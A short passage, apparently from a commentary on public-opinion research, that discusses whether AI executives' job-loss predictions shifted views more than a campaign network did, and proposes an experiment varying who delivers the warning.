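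The industry may well have shifted opinion about jobs more than the network did. Trippenbach and colleagues say that recent studies and statements by AI leaders, including Altman and Amodei, made the subject more prominent in the media. An executive who predicts that AI will replace office workers addresses one of Americans' most common worries about AI, probably with more authority than a campaigner. Hoes and Gilardi compared different messages but did not vary the speaker. An experiment that gave people the same prediction from an executive, a professor and a campaign group could show whose warnings they believe.
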